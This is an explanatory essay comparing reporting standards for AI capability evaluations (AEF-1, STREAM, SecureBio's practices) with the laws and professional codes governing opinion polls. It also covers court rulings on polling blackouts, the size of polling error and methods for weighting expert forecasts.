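The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has a professional standard called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write the standard and has explained how it applies the five main principles.

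SecureBio's first principle is sufficient access. It tests models as close as possible to the version the public will get, and also asks for versions without safety training or filters, to see what a model could do if somebody bypassed those safeguards. If its access was inadequate, it says so publicly. The second principle concerns conflicts of interest. SecureBio sometimes takes money from companies to cover the cost of the work, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses whether it received any. Developers have no control over its research or finances.

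Under the third principle, SecureBio keeps control of the analysis, choosing the methods, interpreting the evidence and writing its own public reports. Developers see the reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. The fourth principle requires enough detail on methods and results for readers to interpret them. Under the fifth, SecureBio withholds hazardous biological details and protected intellectual property, says whether the missing material affects its conclusions, and does not let developers remove a result because it is unfavourable.

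This last rule would be hard to enforce, since companies rarely admit to removing a finding because it looks bad. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November study may have been commercially sensitive, as the company said, but it might also have made the company look reckless. A rule about motives gives no way to tell which was the reason for removing it. The requirement to say whether a redaction affects the conclusions is more useful, because the evaluator can meet it without guessing why the developer wanted the redaction.

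AEF-1's protections also don't help when a report is never published. SecureBio says that it follows these principles in every model assessment, but it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its reviews for that company, so it may have full control over what it writes and still be unable to release it. SecureBio says it publishes its own report or statement "where public disclosure is appropriate", to keep developers from presenting its findings out of context, and it has done so for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A further rule could require evaluators to list every assessment they have completed, including those they can't publish, so that readers would at least know that a report was missing.

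SecureBio has gone beyond AEF-1 to protect its tests. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on questions that companies may have seen. If a model does much better on the second set, contamination is a likely explanation. SecureBio reports only overall scores, so that developers can't train a model to fix particular wrong answers. It also publishes corrections when it finds mistakes.

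The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, takes a different approach. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outside evaluators "where appropriate" to confirm their claims or add expertise, so the developer decides whether it needs one. AEF-1 addresses what happens after that decision. Before signing a contract, an evaluator can enforce the standard only by turning down work offered on unacceptable terms, which may be hard for a small evaluator if another would accept them. The standard will be stronger if most competent evaluators adopt it, because developers will then have few alternatives. Once its terms are in a contract, a court can enforce them.

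### Do checklists change what people report?

STREAM is too new to have a track record, so the best evidence on reporting standards comes from medicine. CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first published in 1996. Many medical journals endorse it, with policies ranging from recommending it to authors to requiring a completed checklist with every manuscript.

In a 2012 systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues gathered 50 evaluations of the CONSORT checklist, covering 16,604 trials. They mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't. Reporting was better in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five.

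The biggest difference was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, a doctor can steer sicker patients away from one group and bias the trial. In endorsing journals, 45 per cent of trials described it adequately, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. The review's pooled ratio across the separate evaluations was 1.81, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.61.

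The CONSORT checklist may have nearly doubled the reporting of an essential safeguard, but more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still failed to describe it. Even the improvement is uncertain, because journals were not randomly assigned to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may have had stricter editors or better authors to begin with. Fewer than a tenth of the evaluations adjusted for such differences. The review also measured what articles reported, not whether doctors understood them better.

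AI developers have less reason to comply with reporting guidelines than medical authors do. A journal can reject a paper that omits an item, whereas a company publishes its model report on its own website. McCaslin and colleagues describe a reproducibility checklist that the NeurIPS machine learning conference introduced in 2019, and say that similar requirements are now common at conferences. But a company doesn't need a conference to accept its model report. Customers and governments could enforce the guidelines by refusing to rely on scores reported without the required details. EvalEval's catalogue instead relies on mild embarrassment, since each model's page shows what share of its results the developer has documented. People can read too much into that percentage, and EvalEval advises developers to treat a low one as a list of work to do, not as a verdict.

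Researchers could test whether the STREAM checklist works by comparing new reports with those from spring 2025, scoring both the biology sections and the sections on cyberattacks, which STREAM doesn't yet cover. If they scored only the biology sections, they would credit the checklist with any improvement that was already under way. If a company went from meeting 40 to 60 per cent of the criteria on biology and from 40 to 50 per cent on cyberattacks, about half of the improvement in biology might be due to the checklist. Even this comparison could understate the effect, because people who learn to write a good biology section may well apply the same habits to other sections.

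### Rewriting a headline score

Suppose that a company announces: "Our new model scores 59 per cent on an expert virology test, level with its predecessor." The company and the figures below are invented, apart from the three scores for the two models, which match those of o3 and o1. The test has 300 questions, and each model answered each question once. A version that meets the guidelines could read:

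> The new model answered 132 of 300 virology troubleshooting questions fully correctly, or 44 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 38 to 50 per cent, which accounts for the choice of questions and for chance in a single attempt. The previous model scored 35 per cent (30 to 41). Fifteen virologists with internet access, each answering 20 questions in their own field, averaged 28 per cent (20 to 36). Both models scored 59 per cent on an easier version, where each question has one correct choice, probably because that version no longer separates them. The company tested the model it is releasing, with safeguards switched off and prompts tuned on other questions. Before the test, it told a government institute that a score below the virologists' average would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. The model scored higher, so the company cannot rule out that ability and has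 added safeguards. The test measures written advice and does not show whether a novice could do the laboratory work. An outside evaluator wrote the questions, keeps them private and has confirmed the scores. The company paid the evaluator's costs, and payment did not depend on the result.

The original headline gave the impression that nothing had changed, whereas the rewritten statement reports a gain of 9 points. If the two models' results are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the gain is about 1 to 17 points. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

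The virologists' score helps readers most, since few know whether 44 per cent is good. The threshold is the next most helpful, because the company set it before the test and couldn't move it after seeing the result. The interval shows how far the figure might shift, but on its own it would not have corrected the original headline, because "59 per cent, with an interval of 53 to 64" for both models would still have suggested that the new one was no better.

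A full STREAM report would need more than this, including a sample question, a description of the prompts, a forecast of near-term improvement and the time the safety team had to study the results. Those details belong in the model report, where specialists will look for them. Newspapers will shorten even the three paragraphs above, so the company should write the short version itself:

> The new model answered 44 per cent of hard virology questions correctly (95 per cent interval 38 to 50), compared with 28 per cent for a small group of virologists (20 to 36). The test covered written answers, not laboratory work.

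## How the publication of opinion polls is regulated

Pollsters have had rules about publication for decades, while AI evaluators have had reporting checklists for only a few years. Some countries impose a blackout, which bans the publication of poll results for a set time before a vote. Others impose disclosure requirements instead, and some do both. Pollsters' associations have also written customary practices into codes for their members.

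### Blackouts

Italy combines a blackout with disclosure rules. Its Law No. 28 of 2000 bans the publication of electoral polls from 15 days before an election until voting closes, so the newest published poll is at least two weeks old when people vote. According to ODIHR's *Laws and Regulations Restricting the Publication of Electoral Opinion Polls* (2003), a comparative study from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, anyone who publishes a poll before the blackout must state its method, sample size, date and response rate. The same details go to a government department, which posts them on a website.

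Most of what is known about blackouts worldwide comes from surveys by two international bodies, the World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR) and ESOMAR, which represents market researchers. *The Freedom to Publish Opinion Poll Results* (Chung, 2012) covered 85 countries and territories. Of the 83 that answered the question about blackouts, 38 (46 per cent) had one. *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2023* (WAPOR, 2023) covered 157 countries and also found blackouts in 46 per cent, but a further 24 countries do not permit election polls. Among countries that permit them, the share with a blackout is about 54 per cent.

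Blackouts are most common in Latin America. The 2017 edition of *Freedom to Publish Public Opinion Research* (Carballo, Chung and Johnson) reports them in 17 of the 19 countries surveyed there, all but the Dominican Republic and Suriname. Bolivia and Honduras banned publication for 30 days or more. *Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World* (Frankovic and Jodice, 2024) reports that by the 2023 edition the share of countries with blackouts was 79 per cent in Latin America and 65 per cent in Europe. Half of the Latin American blackouts lasted a week or more, compared with fewer than one in five in Europe. WAPOR and ESOMAR planned the next edition for 2026, but in June of that year WAPOR's website still listed the 2023 report as the latest.

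These counts come from an expert survey, and some of the answers look wrong. Chung's survey had 131 respondents for 85 countries, so many countries relied on one person's knowledge of the law. The 2012 edition lists Canada with a three-day blackout, although the Canada Elections Act of 2000 bans new polls only on polling day. It lists Singapore with a one-day blackout, but ODIHR describes a ban in Singapore's 2001 Act that lasts the whole campaign. The 2017 edition names Singapore among the countries that had tightened their rules, but part of the reported tightening may only reflect a more accurate answer to the same question.

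A blackout stops people from publishing polls, but parties, banks and newspapers can still commission them. Frankovic, Johnson and Stavrakantonaki object in *Freedom to Conduct Opinion Polls* (2018) that only those who can pay then know how the race stands. The French Senate made a similar complaint about France's old seven-day ban, under which journalists could use poll results to guide their reporting but could not share them with readers. Rumours about polls also tend to replace published polls. In Honduras in 2017, a close election followed a 30-day blackout, both sides claimed fraud, and protests turned violent. Frankovic and colleagues think late polls could have prepared the public for a close result, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the violence. They wrote the report for pollsters' associations, which have an interest in the matter.

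Poll results can also get out despite a ban. In 1997 several French newspapers either defied the seven-day ban or told readers where to find the results on the internet. The resulting prosecutions led France's highest court of appeal to hold that the ban violated the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. A February 2002 law cut the ban to 24 hours.

### Canada's three-day ban in court

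In *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada examined the arguments for a polling blackout step by step. During the last three days before a federal election, section 322.1 of the Canada Elections Act banned the publication of opinion surveys about voting intentions. Two newspaper companies, Thomson and Southam, challenged the ban. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld it, but the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to three on 29 May 1998 (Supreme Court of Canada, *Judgment in Appeal*, 1998).

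All eight judges agreed that the ban infringed freedom of expression, which the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects. They disagreed over whether the government had justified it. Canadian courts decide this by the Oakes test, named after an earlier case. Torys (2026), a law firm, lists its four requirements:

1. The law must have a pressing and substantial objective.
2. It must have a rational connection to that objective.
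3. It must impair the right as little as possible.
4. Its benefits must be in proportion to the harm it does to the right.

The government offered two objectives. The first was to give voters a rest period to think about the issues without a barrage of polls, which the majority did not find pressing enough. The second was to leave time for people to scrutinise inaccurate polls before the vote. *R. v. Bryan* (Bredt and Finley, 2008), a law review article that follows the reasoning paragraph by paragraph, reports that Justice Bastarache accepted this objective for the majority, though he thought some of the evidence overstated it.

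He distinguished two groups of voters whom the ban might protect. Some wrongly assume that polls predict the result perfectly, and would rely on them too much even if every poll were sound. Others know that polls are fallible but are misled by a particular poll whose errors nobody has yet exposed.

The ban's connection to its objective was doubtful. Pollsters at the time did not have to publish their methods, so critics might be unable to scrutinise a poll however many days they had. A ban can also block the best check on a bad poll, which is another poll. If a poll published on the last day before a three-day blackout wrongly shows one party 8 points ahead, nobody can legally publish a new poll that might contradict it until voting is over.

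The government also lacked evidence of harm. In earlier cases on hate propaganda and obscenity, the court had let governments rely on a "reasoned apprehension of harm", a sensible inference in place of scientific proof. It allowed this where the expression seemed to undermine some people's position as equal members of society and the harm was hard to measure. Bastarache would not extend this to polls. He saw no evidence that Canadian voters were vulnerable in relation to pollsters and the press, and he presumed that they could learn from experience and judge sources for themselves. *Horse race of another kind* (Cameron, 1999) quotes his view that the government's case was "gravely insulting" to voters.

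The court decided the case mainly on the third requirement, that the law impair the right as little as possible. Parliament could have required the press to publish each survey's methodology, which would have helped voters judge polls without hiding any of them. ODIHR's summary stresses this alternative and the court's refusal to take the most naive voter as its standard. In weighing proportionality, the majority found that the ban seriously restricted political speech and had only speculative benefits. The ban also gave voters the impression that the government could stop the media from publishing facts.

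Justice Gonthier, writing for the three dissenters, argued that freedom of expression matters because it serves truth, political participation and self-fulfilment, and that a ban that made votes better informed served the same ends. He accepted that other speakers normally correct misleading claims in an open debate, but thought the last three days of a campaign were an exception because a correction published after the election comes too late to help voters. In his view, Parliament needed only a reasonable basis for choosing 72 hours, and judges should not second-guess its choice between credible experts.

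Disclosure does not fully answer the argument about timing. If a newspaper prints a flawed poll with its full methodology on the evening before a vote, critics have only a few hours to find the flaw and reach the people who saw the headline. Parliament seems to have accepted a little of this argument, since the Act of 2000 kept a ban on new polls on polling day.

Cameron welcomes the result but thinks the dissent had the better argument from precedent. In *Libman*, a case about a Quebec referendum law, the court had unanimously accepted that strict controls on campaigning could be reasonable, and had called for some deference to legislators because social science "does not lend itself to precise proof". The *Thomson* majority treated polls differently, reasoning that they inform voters, whereas unlimited campaign spending can distort voters' choice. Cameron objects that this reasoning protects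 speech because judges find the speech rational, when they should ask whether it does harm.

In later cases the court demanded less evidence. In *Harper* (2004), Bastarache himself wrote the judgment upholding limits on election spending by outside groups, and deferred to Parliament partly because the harm was so hard to measure. In *Bryan* (2007), the court upheld a ban on transmitting results to districts where people were still voting, on the grounds of "informational equality", the idea that some voters should not have general access to relevant information that others lack. A government could cite that idea to defend a polling-day ban, but it supports a long blackout poorly, since only the people who commission private polls would see new figures.

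### Disclosure required by law

After the *Thomson* decision, Canada's Parliament wrote the alternative into the Act of 2000. The first person to publish a new election survey, and anyone who publishes it within the next 24 hours, must state:

- who sponsored the survey
- who conducted it
- when they conducted it
- the population from which they drew the sample
- how many people they contacted
- the margin of error, if one applies

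A careful reader can use these facts to estimate a poll's response rate. For a simple random sample, a margin of error of *m* at 95 per cent confidence implies a sample of about 0.96/*m*² people, so a margin of 3.1 points means that about 1,000 people answered. If the pollster contacted 20,000, only 5 per cent of them took part, and the reader has reason to worry that the other 95 per cent would have answered differently. Weighting makes the estimate less exact, and few readers will do the calculation, but a rival pollster or a specialist journalist can.

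The duty ends after a day. A columnist who repeats the figure a week later can give only the percentage, and so can a party that prints it in a leaflet in the last days of the campaign.

France required disclosure long before Canada did. Its law of 19 July 1977 obliges the media to give details of a poll's methodology, and it created the Commission des sondages to oversee compliance. The commission can order an outlet that breaks the rules to publish a correction, so the missing information reaches much the same audience as the original poll. France kept these disclosure rules when it shortened its blackout in 2002.

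Chung's 2012 survey asked which facts publishers had to disclose in each country, and whether a law or a professional code required disclosure. Some countries had both and appear in both columns.

| What publishers must disclose | Required by law (share of 85 countries) | Required by a code |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned the poll | 35% | 47% |
| Area covered | 25% | 58% |
| Dates of interviews | 25% | 58% |
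| Margin of error | 24% | 49% |
| Question wording | 21% | 49% |
| Characteristics of the sample | 20% | 55% |
| Mode of interview | 19% | 55% |
| Response rate | 15% | 38% |

Legislators care most about who paid for a poll, which is consistent with the fear that parties will publish fake polls. The response rate comes last in both columns, although it is the best available indication of errors that the margin of error leaves out. Question wording is also low on the legal list, and without it readers cannot tell whether framing affected the answers.

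A regulator with power over polls can use it for other purposes. Frankovic and Jodice report that 36 per cent of countries have a government body that controls how pollsters work. In 19 countries, about one in eight, people have been arrested for conducting polls, and in 16 for reporting them. Carballo and colleagues report that in April 2017 government forces in Ecuador confiscated computers from the polling firm Cedatos and arrested two of its employees, apparently because the government disliked its exit polls. Both were later released. Weak enforcement is a more ordinary problem. Frankovic and colleagues say that states often lack the money or the will to apply their rules.

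### Rules that pollsters set for themselves

In a 1999 recommendation, the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights body, asked for "regulatory or self-regulatory frameworks" to ensure that the media name who paid for a poll and who conducted it, and give its method, sample, margin of error and dates. It left all other questions of presentation to the media.

In the United States, where ODIHR doubts that a blackout would survive a constitutional challenge, the polling profession sets its own disclosure standards. The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) asks researchers to publish their sponsor, question wording, population, sampling method, dates, sample size and weighting along with their results, as well as a general statement of the study's limitations. Polling organisations that join AAPOR's Transparency Initiative commit to releasing this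 kind of information every time, and can lose their membership if they don't.

AAPOR's other sanction is public censure. In 2009 it censured Gilbert Burnham, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, for refusing to disclose basic details of a survey that had estimated civilian deaths in the Iraq war. The censure could not force him to release them, but it made his refusal public.

ESOMAR requires its members to agree to follow its code of conduct and the guidelines on opinion polls that it shares with WAPOR. The guidelines list the information that every public release and the pollster's website must contain. The British Polling Council, an association of polling companies, requires members to post detailed tables on their websites within two working days of a poll's publication, with the client's name, the dates, the method, the sample size, the weighting and the full question wording.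 It can expel a company that refuses.

The council's rules apply to pollsters but not to the newspapers that print their headline figures. British readers can find a poll's tables, but they have to look for them. The rules therefore do more to help specialists check a poll than to inform ordinary readers.

The BBC's internal guidelines fill part of that gap because they govern journalists. In the 2003 version listed by ODIHR, the BBC would not lead a programme with a poll of voting intentions, put one in a headline, or rely on the interpretation of whoever had commissioned the poll. If the difference between the leading parties was within the combined margin of error, its reporters had to say so. This rule goes further than any of the disclosure lists because it requires reporters to tell the audience what the margin of error implies, as well as its size. The BBC adopted the guidelines after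 the 1992 general election, when nearly all the published polls were wrong.

Custom can also have nearly the same effect as a blackout. ODIHR found no legal restrictions on pre-election polls in Sweden, yet no media organisation there published one later than the day before the vote.

Frankovic and Jodice found that only 30 per cent of countries have a professional association that can hear complaints about polls, up from 24 per cent in 2017. The share was 71 per cent in North America and the Caribbean, and 15 per cent in Latin America, where blackouts are also most common. This pattern is consistent with governments stepping in where the profession is weak, but heavy state control could equally be the reason associations are weak.

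### Do people follow the rules?

The evidence on compliance is mostly opinion. In the 2017 survey, 21 per cent of national informants said that most pollsters in their country followed the international codes, 26 per cent said some did, 28 per cent said few did and 7 per cent said none did. The rest did not know. Reported compliance was highest in Europe, where 56 per cent said that most or some pollsters complied.

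Informants were more critical of journalists. In the 2023 survey, 43 per cent rated press coverage of polls as low in quality and 23 per cent as high. In 2017, dissatisfied informants in Latin America mostly blamed reporters for understanding polls poorly (82 per cent), publishing only the main result (76 per cent) and omitting relevant details (71 per cent). Disclosure rules are meant to prevent the last two. However, the informants were mainly survey professionals, and those whose work has been badly reported are unlikely to judge the press neutrally.

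Researchers could measure compliance by collecting every report of a new poll in the first 24 hours after its publication during a Canadian campaign and counting how many gave all six required facts. A second count, of reports published a few days later when the duty had lapsed, would show how many outlets kept giving the facts by choice. The difference would be a rough measure of the law's effect, as long as outlets do not shorten later reports simply because the poll is old news.

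Survey researchers evidently think the press still needs help. In August 2026 the European Survey Research Association issued a statement on opinion polls. Seddig (2026), in *Why ESRA is Publishing a Statement on Opinion Polls*, invites members to translate the statement and work more closely with journalists.

### The margin of error and the actual error

Even if pollsters followed the rules perfectly, their published margins of error would still mislead readers. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared 4,221 American polls from the last weeks of 608 state-level races with the results. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the stated margins implied.

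Counting only sampling error makes a large difference in a close race. Suppose a poll of about 1,100 people puts a candidate at 52 per cent. The standard error from sampling alone is 1.5 points, so the publisher prints a margin of plus or minus 3 points. This implies that the candidate has about a 91 per cent chance of being ahead. If the real standard error is twice as large, the correct margin is 6 points and the chance is about 75 per cent. The publisher can therefore comply with the disclosure law and still leave readers far too confident.

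Polls of the same election tend to be wrong in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't remove all of the error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that this shared error averages about 2 points. If ten polls each have an independent sampling error of 1.5 points, their average has a sampling error of only about 0.5 points, but the shared error of 2 points remains. Pollsters often struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so they make similar mistakes.

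The polling industry itself sometimes confuses these concepts. In a foreword to the 2017 report, ESOMAR's director-general described a database of more than 35,000 published polls in which "the margin of error (i.e. the number of polls that got it 'wrong')" was under 3 per cent. The margin of error is a different quantity from the share of polls that got a result wrong, and either can be low when the other is not.

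The British Polling Council changed its rules in 2018 to address the gap between polls' stated and actual error. The change followed an inquiry into the 2015 general election, when polls wrongly showed the two main parties level, mainly because their samples were unrepresentative. Members must now publish a statement of uncertainty based on how far polls have missed in the past. The standard wording gives a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support lies within 4 points of the poll's figure, and a 2 in 3 chance that it lies within 2 points. For a sample of 1,000, the textbook formula would give a 9 in 10 range of only about 2.6 points either way. The council's wider range includes the bias that the formula ignores, assuming the next election's errors resemble those of recent ones. The council can calculate this range only because each election shows how wrong the polls were.

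## Whether polling rules fit evaluations and expert surveys

Nobody can write a warning like the British Polling Council's for a figure that can never be checked against an actual outcome. Other polling rules depend on other features of polls, so whether a rule suits AI figures depends on which features those figures share with polls.

| Feature | Election polls | Capability evaluations | Expert risk surveys |
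|---|---|---|---|
| Defined population | Yes, though pollsters must guess who will turn out | Seldom, since nobody has a list of all software tasks or all virology problems | Partly, since a survey can list authors but nobody agrees who counts as an expert |
| Random sample | Attempted, though few people answer | Rarely, since testers collect tasks that they can score | Sometimes; AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach |
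| Truth revealed later | On election night | In part, once people use the model for real work | For short-range questions, but not for extinction |
| Fixed date of decision | Yes | No, since companies release models and governments pass laws all year | No |
| Many independent producers | Usually | Many for released models, very few for unreleased ones | Few, often a year or more apart |
| Who pays | Media, parties and campaigns | Developers, governments and donors | Mainly donors, some with a stake in the debate |

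A pollster can sample from the electoral roll, but METR had no list of the world's software tasks to sample from. It collected 228 tasks that people could do and a program could score. Its uncertainty interval applies to tasks like those, and nobody knows what share of real work they represent. Comparing results from different organizations exposes mistakes that a methods statement doesn't. If one pollster in ten finds a landslide, readers can compare that poll with the other nine, but only one outside evaluator may have studied an unreleased model.

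Naming the sponsor depends on none of the six features and matters at least as much for AI, where the company being tested may be paying the tester. Publishing the exact questions works for expert surveys but can contaminate an evaluation. Margins of error require a random sample, and the Polling Council's warning requires a series of past results. A blackout requires a known date and a good reason to withhold the figure from the people who will decide.

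### A ban before a vote on an AI bill

If a legislature banned the publication of new capability results in the two weeks before a vote on an AI bill, the length of the ban would have precedents. Frankovic and Jodice count 13 countries with polling blackouts of two weeks or more. International texts tend to favour shorter bans. Of those collected by the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, one allows a ban for "a limited period" before an election, and another recommends that states consider 24 to 36 hours.

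Those texts concern polls, which give voters information about how other voters intend to vote, whereas capability results give legislators information about the technology that the bill would regulate. Banning these results before a vote would be more like banning crash-test results before a vote on car safety, and it's hard to imagine anyone proposing that.

Unlike an election, a bill can also involve votes on several days. If it needs a committee vote and a floor vote in each of two chambers, then a final vote on an agreed text, five separate two-week bans would total ten weeks, or more if a vote is postponed. Whoever schedules the votes could block an awkward report by calling a vote just before its planned publication. In California, the ban would also conflict with SB 53, which requires developers to publish risk summaries when they release a model. Exempting legally required documents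 would solve that problem, but developers could then publish their own results while independent evaluators could not.

Most of the withheld results would make little difference. If time horizons double every four months, the frontier rises by about 8 per cent in two weeks, which is negligible beside an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Legislators with last month's figures are hardly worse informed than those with today's. The ban would matter when a result departed from the trend, which is the kind of result legislators most need to see.

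The best argument for the ban is Justice Gonthier's in the *Thomson* case, that a flawed figure published at the last moment misleads people before anyone can correct it. A lobbyist could time a dubious score that way. But a legislature, unlike an electorate, can postpone its vote. It can also question the evaluator at a hearing or amend the law the following year. It could require anyone who publishes a result in those two weeks to give its advisers the data on the same day, which would speed up scrutiny instead of only allowing time for it, as a ban does.

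### Who could expel an evaluator

Pollsters' self-regulation depends on a body that can admit, inspect and exclude members. To join AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, an organisation submits two survey reports, which two reviewers check against the association's disclosure list. The check takes about a month. Reviewers ask for recent reports every two years. They check only what the organisation discloses and do not judge the quality of its methods. Membership has been free since 2017.

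Surveys of AI researchers already fall within this scheme. AAPOR includes "people working in particular sectors" among the populations its rules cover and accepts applicants from any country, so AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute could apply. In its *Disclosure Standards*, AAPOR also claims the right to censure researchers who aren't members. Its three journals have a stronger sanction. Amstat News' *AAPOR’s Polling Transparency Initiative Officially Launches* reports that they require the full list of disclosures with every manuscript. That sanction would come too late for most AI surveys, though. By the time a journal published AI Impacts' 2023 paper, the results had been public for more than a year.

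The AI Evaluator Forum could admit and expel evaluators under its standard, AEF-1. But expulsion is a penalty only if others refuse to work with the expelled evaluator, and for unreleased models the developer would have to refuse. A political party can't stop a pollster it dislikes from telephoning voters, but a developer can deny access to an evaluator it dislikes, so developers might be less willing to work with members of a strict professional body. Governments could change this by accepting only reports from members in good standing when a law calls for an outside assessment.

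A developer can publish its own models' scores on its website without anyone else's approval. But owners of benchmarks and public catalogues could refuse to list scores with missing details, and newspapers could adopt rules like the BBC's for polls. Both measures would limit how many people saw the scores.

At present, rival organizations do some of the checking on how results are reported. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the forecasting firm Good Judgment complained that a February 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute had left out nuance from the institute's full report. Good Judgment works in the same field, so it has an interest in the dispute. AAPOR's rules wouldn't have settled the matter, because they allow a short summary as long as it refers readers to a full account of the method.

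### A pollster's disclosure sheet for an AI survey

*AAPOR-Required Disclosure Elements*, a form for authors submitting to a polling journal, requires them to say which items don't apply to their data and why. Applied to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AAPOR's eleven items come out like this, with most of the entries taken from Grace's own account:

| Item | Entry for the 2023 survey | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
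| Strategy | Survey of AI researchers, with question versions assigned at random | Yes |
| Sponsor and conductor | AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, and the names of its funders | Yes |
| Question wording | Full text, with all three versions of the extinction question | Yes |
| Population | Authors at five AI conferences and in one journal | Yes, if nobody calls them "AI experts" in general |
| Recruitment | About 20,000 people, everyone with a findable address; $50 each; advance notice and many reminders; topic given as "the future of AI progress" | Yes |
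| Mode | Online, after a personal invitation, with the languages offered | Yes |
| Dates | The days in 2023 when the survey was open | Yes |
| Sample size and precision | 2,778 people; most questions went to between 5 and 50 per cent of them | Size yes, margin of error only in part |
| Weighting | Whether AI Impacts weighted the answers, and to what totals | Only in part |
| Data quality | On average 96 per cent of those shown a question answered it; any checks for careless or duplicate answers | Yes |
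| Limitations | Inconsistent forecasts, unclear meaning of "extremely bad" outcomes, non-response | Yes |

The margin of error is the worst fit. AI Impacts invited everyone on its list, so it did not draw a random sample. The textbook formula would still give a margin of about 2 points for 2,778 people, but it would ignore any non-response bias. The formula can measure the sampling error from randomly assigning questions, however. For a question shown to 5 per cent of respondents, or about 139 people, a share near one half would have a margin of about 8 points.

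Weighting usually corrects a sample towards known totals, such as the census count of men and women, but there is no census of AI researchers. AI Impacts looked up details of many people who hadn't replied, which it could use for limited weighting. Women were about one in ten of those it invited and replied at two thirds of the average rate, so counting each woman's answer about one and a half times would restore their share. Correcting for people its list never included is harder. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* reminds members to describe any part of the population their list misses and, if possible, estimate its size, but nobody has a good estimate of how many researchers inside companies no longer publish.

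AAPOR's newest disclosure rules suit AI research surprisingly well. Members must now say whether a sample includes AI-generated answers and, if it does, make clear that not all the participants were human. Risk analysts have begun to use simulated participants. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 paper, describes a method from the group SaferAI that combines panels of human experts with experts simulated by language models. The paper treats both as sources of risk estimates, so readers need to know how much each contributed to a published probability.

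The sheet has no line for two things AI surveys need to report: the spread of answers and any evidence of the respondents' forecasting skill. Poll results already include the spread because they give the share of respondents who chose each answer, and pollsters don't need evidence of forecasting skill.

The sheet fits capability evaluations less well. Its lines for sponsor, dates and limitations still apply, but it has none for elicitation or safeguards. STREAM covers both, so evaluators would do better to start from that.

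### Weighting experts by what they know

A poll counts every voter equally because every vote counts equally, but there is no such reason to weight all forecasters equally. Roger Cooke's procedure, the classical model, weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Colson and Cooke (2018) describe it in *Expert Elicitation*.

Each expert gives three values for every uncertain quantity: a low one with a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle one, and a high one with a 95 per cent chance of being too high. The low and high values form a 90 per cent range. Some of the quantities are targets, which nobody can look up, and the others are calibration questions. Suppose an expert answers ten calibration questions and three of the true values fall outside her ranges. If her ranges were as reliable as she claimed, she would miss three or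 more about 7 per cent of the time, so her score for statistical accuracy is 0.07. With four misses the score is 0.01, and with five it is 0.002.

An expert could avoid misses by giving absurdly wide ranges, so the method also scores how informative the ranges are. For the share of a population exposed to a hazard, 5 to 10 per cent is more useful than 3 to 90. Analysts give no weight to experts below a cut-off for accuracy and weight the others by the product of their accuracy and informativeness scores. Accuracy scores vary between experts by several orders of magnitude and informativeness scores only by a factor of about three, so an expert who is usually wrong can't make up for it with narrow ranges.

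In one application, nine specialists estimated how much invasive species had cost the Great Lakes. Their accuracy scores on 13 calibration questions ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. Weighting all nine equally produced a combined score of 0.044, while the classical model gave weight to only two and scored 0.928. The central estimates of damage were similar, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34 per cent wider.

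Across 33 studies, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05 for statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke also report that experts' ratings of one another follow experience and publication record, not accuracy. This is a concern for surveys of AI researchers, which select people by their publications.

Performance weighting does better than equal weighting, but by less than the Great Lakes figures suggest, because analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when tested that way. On questions not used to set the weights, they were less statistically accurate than equal weights, but still did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy with informativeness.

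The method is very poorly suited to estimating the risk of extinction. Colson and Cooke would use expert judgement for quantities that could in principle be measured, such as the toxicity of a new substance, and warn that expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. The method is much better suited to estimating how much a chatbot raises a novice's chance of completing one laboratory step, and results from forthcoming trials could serve as calibration questions. Researchers have also used it for remote quantities, such as this century's sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* justifies that use by citing the method's record in 45 earlier studies.

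Benchmark scores could provide many calibration questions for AI experts, but the scores tend to rise together, so the questions are not independent. If an expert's hits and misses on any two of ten benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the ten would provide about as much information as two independent questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this kind of dependence.

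The Sheffield protocol (SHELF) produces a single answer through discussion. Experts first record their own judgements. A facilitator then leads them through their differences, and together they agree on a probability distribution. In *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, O'Hagan (2023) describes this as agreeing on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing them all, even if nobody's own view has changed. The protocol can be used where no calibration questions exist, but it does not test the answer, and Colson and Cooke object that group discussion can fail to overcome bad group dynamics.

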